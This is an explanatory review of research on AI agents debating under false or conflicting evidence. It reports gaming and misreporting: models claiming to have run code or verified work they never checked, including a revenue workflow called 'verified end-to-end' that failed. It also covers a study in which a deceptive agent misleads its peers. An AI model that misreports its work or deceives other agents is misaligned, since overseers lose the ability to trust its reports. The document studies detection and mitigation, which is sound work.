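Agents sometimes report using tools they don't have. In 2025, the research lab Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for running code. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test for similar claims about tools the model didn't receive.

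Agents with tools can also overstate what they checked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers 886 sessions in which company staff used a near-final version of Mythos 5 for everyday work. Claude screened the sessions for problems, and people then sorted the results. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which summarizes the findings, the model claimed 16 times to have finished or verified work when it hadn't, and stated unverified guesses as facts 41 times.

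In one of these sessions, Mythos 5 changed a workflow for reporting revenue. It checked the structure and data types and ran a simulation, but never ran the workflow itself. It then told the user the change was "verified end-to-end". When the user ran the workflow, it failed immediately.

In another session, the model reported that a fault in a password vault could let one customer's requests use another customer's credentials. It had opened a test session to investigate but had done nothing in it. The model admitted this only after the user questioned the claim.

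Sixteen cases in 886 sessions is about one in 55, but the true number could be higher if the screening missed some. Milder versions also occurred in ordinary work. In one of four sessions that Anthropic chose as typical, the model claimed that a test run had verified its code, although the code had changed after the run.

Rates vary widely between models and tests. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the same system card, reports that in one test 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may therefore misreport their work much less often, but they still do it sometimes.

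Checking an agent's reasoning for a stated intention to lie may not reveal a false report in advance. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes the AI Village, a project in which 16 models each worked for dozens to hundreds of hours. The organizers saw many false statements that made the agents look good, but they never found an agent that lied after stating in its reasoning that it intended to.

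### What another agent can detect

In most debates, agents read each other's messages but not the records of each other's tool calls. The table shows what a second agent could notice with each, as inferred from the failures above:

| Failure | From the message alone | From the execution record |
|---|---|---|
| Program solves the wrong problem | Only if the message describes the method | Yes, by reading the code |
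| Calculation replaces an argument | Often, because the derivation is missing | Yes |
| Agent ignores a correct output | No | Yes, by comparing output and answer |
| Call only confirms an earlier answer | Rarely | Yes, if the record includes the reasoning |
| Agent gets stuck on failed calls | Only if it reports them | Yes |
| Agent reports a check it never ran | No | Yes, because the call is missing |

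A second agent can still find some wrong answers by solving the problem itself, but it can't tell from the message whether a reported check took place. The more often agents report passes without running the check, the weaker the evidence a reported pass provides. In the earlier example, the checker passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If an agent's answer has a 60% chance of being right, a genuine pass raises that to 87%. If the agent skips the check on 30% of questions and reports a pass anyway, a reported pass raises it to only 76%. If it does this on 2% of questions, a reported pass raises it to 86%, so rare false reports weaken the evidence only slightly unless they are concentrated on questions the agent is likely to get wrong.

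One session with Mythos 5 comes closer to a debate because it involved two agents. After a software release caused errors, a sub-agent blamed the release for a particular alert, and Mythos 5 passed this on to the user without checking. Timestamps in the record showed that the alert had gone off three and a half minutes before the release. Mythos 5 could have caught the mistake from these timestamps, but it didn't look at them until the user asked whether the alert was related.

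The reader also has to know which checks the task required. In the revenue case, the record included several genuine checks and nothing false. To catch the error, a second agent would have had to notice that a full run was missing.

Accepting only objections that cite data doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can invent the data. A more reliable approach would be for the software to attach each tool's actual output to the agent's message, much as Khan and colleagues' software labeled quotations it found in the story. Other agents then wouldn't have to read the whole record, which could use up the room they need for reasoning. For programs, a second agent could also repeat the check, as the user did when the revenue workflow failed.

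## Experiments with false or conflicting evidence

When an outside source is wrong, discussion can correct the agents that relied on it or spread the error to the others. The outcome depends largely on how many agents received the false evidence and whether the others have the information needed to reject it.

### False passages for one, two or three agents

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) planted false passages in debates among three copies of a model. No agent was trying to deceive the others. A language model wrote each passage to suggest a wrong answer without stating it. For example, one question was which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia, but the passage describes a cultural exchange between Vietnam and the country with code 856, which is Laos.

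One, two or all three agents received the passage as extra information. In the baseline, the same number of agents read it, but all three answered separately and a majority vote decided the final answer. Without this baseline, a debate with one misled agent could look robust even if the discussion achieved nothing, because the other two would outvote it.

These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and gpt-oss-120b. The debates also ended in a vote:

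| Agents with the false passage | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments, debate | 88.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 | 43.5 |
| Moral judgments, separate answers | 88.3 | 85.9 | 37.4 | 27.5 |
| Commonsense, debate | 85.2 | 74.5 | 59.7 | 48.5 |
| Commonsense, separate answers | 83.8 | 80.0 | 53.4 | 45.8 |
| Linked facts, debate | 51.0 | 45.0 | 36.1 | 31.4 |
| Linked facts, separate answers | 50.3 | 46.0 | 25.5 | 19.7 |

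With one misled agent, debate did worse than separate answers on moral judgments for all three models and was never significantly better on any task. With two or three misled agents, debate usually did better, by up to 24 points. (The main exception was Llama on commonsense questions, where debate stayed about seven points behind.)

A rough calculation explains the reversal. On moral judgments, a single answer was right about 87% of the time without the passage and 29% of the time with it. If three agents answer independently, their majority vote is right 82% of the time with one misled agent and 44% with two. If discussion instead makes everyone adopt the answer of one agent picked at random, the group is right 68% of the time with one misled agent and 48% with two. Discussion gives the minority more influence than a vote does, which helps only when the minority is right.

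Debate's lead when all three agents had read the passage is harder to explain, since no agent could share a view uninfluenced by it. More samples wouldn't have produced the lead, because a vote over 15 answers that all used the passage averaged 26.3% on moral judgments, about the same as a vote over three. Revising their answers may have helped the agents. The prompts also differed, with the debate presenting the passage as part of an agent's role and the baseline presenting it as part of the task.

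The debates used only passages that two models had judged misleading. On moral and commonsense questions, those passages lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the other passages did, so ordinary errors in retrieved text would probably lower accuracy less.

After the first turn, agents were less likely to adopt a conflicting answer from a misled agent than from an unexposed one. But misled agents disagreed with the others more often, which gave them more chances to change minds. Other agents adopted a misled agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last in each turn, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. With one misled agent, accuracy on moral judgments averaged 67.7% when the group took the last speaker's answer, nearly ten points lower than when it voted.

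#### A warning and a verifier

The first of two remedies Becker and colleagues tried was a sentence warning all agents that extra information might be unreliable and telling them to check it against the task and their own knowledge. When all three agents had the false passage, the warning significantly raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points. When only one agent had it, the warning helped in fewer combinations, by 6 to 10 points. The warning did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true or absent, but the measured changes went as low as −6 points, so a small loss is possible.

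The second remedy was a verifier, another model call that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on moral judgments by 7 to 8 points for two of the models. Becker and colleagues blame its timing, because the agents had already stated their solutions. The verifier also judged claims from its own knowledge, without an outside source. It was instructed to list every claim that the task didn't support, which would include true facts the agents had remembered.

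### When each agent has part of the evidence

Becker and colleagues' agents could often answer without the passage. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which no agent could find the answer alone. They used 120 stories in which people move an object from place to place. Five agents played characters who had each seen some of the moves, and together they had to work out where the object ended up.

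In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry. Hannah sees Lucas's move. Mason sees Hannah's move but not Lucas's, so Mason last saw the turnip in the bottle. In the honest version, everyone reports what they saw. In the deceptive version, Hannah claims that the turnip went back to the bottle after Lucas moved it.

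All five agents' testimony goes on a public board, and three rounds of discussion follow. These are the final results for GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok 4.5 combined, in percent of 360 runs per version. A majority means at least three of the four agents other than the one in Hannah's position:

| | All honest | One deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5 | 14.2 |
| Majority for the false location | 4.4 | 43.3 |
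| No majority, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.5 | 42.2 |

Before the agents shared anything, no group had a majority for the true location, and more than 75% of votes were "unknown". In the honest version, reading the testimony raised the share of groups with a correct majority to 61.7%, and discussion added 10.8 percentage points, so most of the benefit came from pooling the evidence. In the deceptive version, discussion raised the share of groups with a majority for the false location from 27.5% to 43.3%.

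Not all of the drop from 72.5% to 14.2% reflects mistakes by the agents. Hannah's story is consistent with what the others saw, because Lucas can't rule out a later move. Yan and colleagues built every deceptive version so that two coherent accounts remain, one ending at the true location and one at the false location. "Unknown" is therefore a reasonable answer, and the clearest failures are the 43.3% of runs in which a majority accepted the false location. An agent able to look in the pantry could settle which account was right, but further discussion could not.

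#### After the deceptive agent leaves

In another test, with GPT-5.5, the agent in Hannah's position left before the discussion. When it left without testifying, the other four agents reached a correct majority in 93 of 120 runs, so they had enough evidence without it. When it gave false testimony before leaving, they reached one in only 37. In the final round, honest agents still cited the false testimony in 273 messages and endorsed its answer in 197 of them.

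Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had no evidence of their own. When the observers only read the transcript, a majority of them chose the false location in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants, and the true location in 32 runs, compared with 31. When observers joined the discussion, the groups became more cautious. Majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but majorities for the true location also became rarer.

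### One agent per document

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a debate can filter out false documents. Its system, MADAM-RAG, gives each retrieved document to a separate agent, which answers from that document alone. An aggregator model then combines the answers and explains its decision. In the next round, each agent rereads its document, reads the aggregator's explanation, and may revise its answer. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer.

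One question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document is about the basketball player, born in 1963, and another is about a professor of the same name, born in 1956. A third gives a false year, 1998. The correct response includes both real years and leaves out 1998. A simple majority vote would fail because it can return only one answer.

The researchers compared MADAM-RAG with a single prompt containing all the documents. An output counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no wrong one. The scores are in percent:

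| | False documents (FaithEval) | Ambiguous names (AmbigDocs) | Both, plus irrelevant pages (RAMDocs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, one prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one prompt | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MADAM-RAG | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one prompt | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

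MADAM-RAG scored higher in every comparison, by 16 to 19 points on the set with false documents. On that set, GPT-4o-mini scored 31.0% with no documents. Its score fell by ten points when it read the documents in a single prompt, but rose above 31.0% with MADAM-RAG.

About two thirds of Llama's improvement over a single prompt on false documents came from the first round, before the agents could respond to each other. In that round, the agents read their documents separately and the aggregator combined their answers. Llama scored 37.8% after this round, and later rounds added 5.3 points.

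The aggregator raised the three-round score by 19 points. This is partly due to the strict scoring, because without an aggregator the software joined all the agents' answers, and one remaining false answer made the whole output wrong. On RAMDocs, a larger share of the aggregator's answers were right over the rounds, but it left out slightly more of the right ones.

The study has no baseline with matched compute. RAMDocs averages 5.5 documents per question, so three rounds can take about 20 model calls, compared with one for the single prompt. A useful control would be to sample the single prompt several times and merge the outputs with another call.

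MADAM-RAG still got about two thirds or more of the RAMDocs questions wrong. Llama's gain there was only 1.8 points, or nine of 500 questions. But when one right answer had up to three supporting documents and another had only one, the single prompt's accuracy fell by as much as 8%, while MADAM-RAG's changed little. The answer with one document was less likely to be overlooked because it had its own agent.

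### Three citations of one page

Giving every document its own agent has a drawback if some of the documents are copies. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at first, and a typical web page gives the right one 65% of the time. Three agents each cite a page, and all three pages agree. If the pages are independent, the odds in favor of their answer are

(0.65 / 0.35)³ ≈ 6.4 to 1,

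so it is right about 86% of the time. If the three pages are copies of one original, the odds are only 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9 to 1, and the answer is right 65% of the time. The second and third citations add nothing.

Many sources fall between these extremes. Two newspapers may interview different people but rely on the same police statement. For estimates with normally distributed errors that all have the same correlation ρ, k sources are worth

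k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With three sources and ρ = 0.5, that is 1.5. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for yes-or-no reports that are right 65% of the time. The last column follows from their values:

| Correlation between three agreeing reports | Worth in independent reports | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
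| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Models then received reports along with an exact statement of how dependent the reports were on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted them almost perfectly. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies as worth about 2.9 independent reports. Telling models to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were copies. The same instruction made the two stronger models less accurate when reports from the same source had independent errors, because it discards useful evidence in that case.

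Agents doing research rarely know how dependent their sources are. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet, often because both had run the same agency story. They also tested how models respond to copies, using false claims about invented people. This is the share of those claims that each model accepted:

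| | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note when the copies were identical. When the three reports were worded differently, it still accepted 36% of the false claims, despite a note that they were rewrites of one story. Text-matching software also has trouble with rewording. Metales and colleagues' program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the versions that language models had rewritten.

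Different documents can also share evidence without sharing any text. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examines medical publications that report on the same clinical trial. Models tend to give these publications too much combined weight, although their data come from one group of patients.

Debate adds more repetition, because agents restate each other's claims in new words. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, an agent could read one witness's false testimony in several honest agents' messages. Debate also makes the agents' own answers less independent. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model debated without tools for twelve rounds. By the end, their three answers were worth roughly one independent vote, while copies that revised their answers alone stayed considerably more independent.

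### When agents reject false evidence

Agents can reject false evidence more easily if they already know something that conflicts with it. On Becker and colleagues' commonsense questions, true evidence spread further than false evidence. Giving a true passage to one of three agents produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent did only 25% to 28% of the harm of giving it to all three.

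Yan and colleagues found the opposite. By the last round, the three agents who hadn't seen the final move endorsed the false location in 70.7% of their public messages and the true one in 25.4%. The stories were invented, so the agents had no background knowledge to compare with the testimony, and the false account was designed to fit the rest of the evidence. The models in Metales and colleagues' experiment similarly accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates.

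The false documents in the MADAM-RAG experiments are real pages in which the researchers replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one. The agents have no tool for checking which page was altered, so they are also limited to the other documents and what the model learned in training. When the researchers added up to three false documents to questions with two right answers, each supported by one document, accuracy fell for every method, but MADAM-RAG remained the most accurate.

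The number of agents exposed to false evidence depends partly on how they search. If all three query the same index, a false page near the top of the results can reach all of them, which was the worst case in Becker and colleagues' experiment. Different search tools reduce this risk only if they lead to different original sources, since two tools can find two copies of the same news agency story. Software could help by tracing each claim to its earliest known source and showing agents only one report per source. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues with real news articles and inserted claims, showing phi4 one report per group of detected copies cut the share of copied lies it accepted from at least 57% to 9%. This method didn't solve the problem of separate outlets agreeing to publish the same lie, because their reports look independent.
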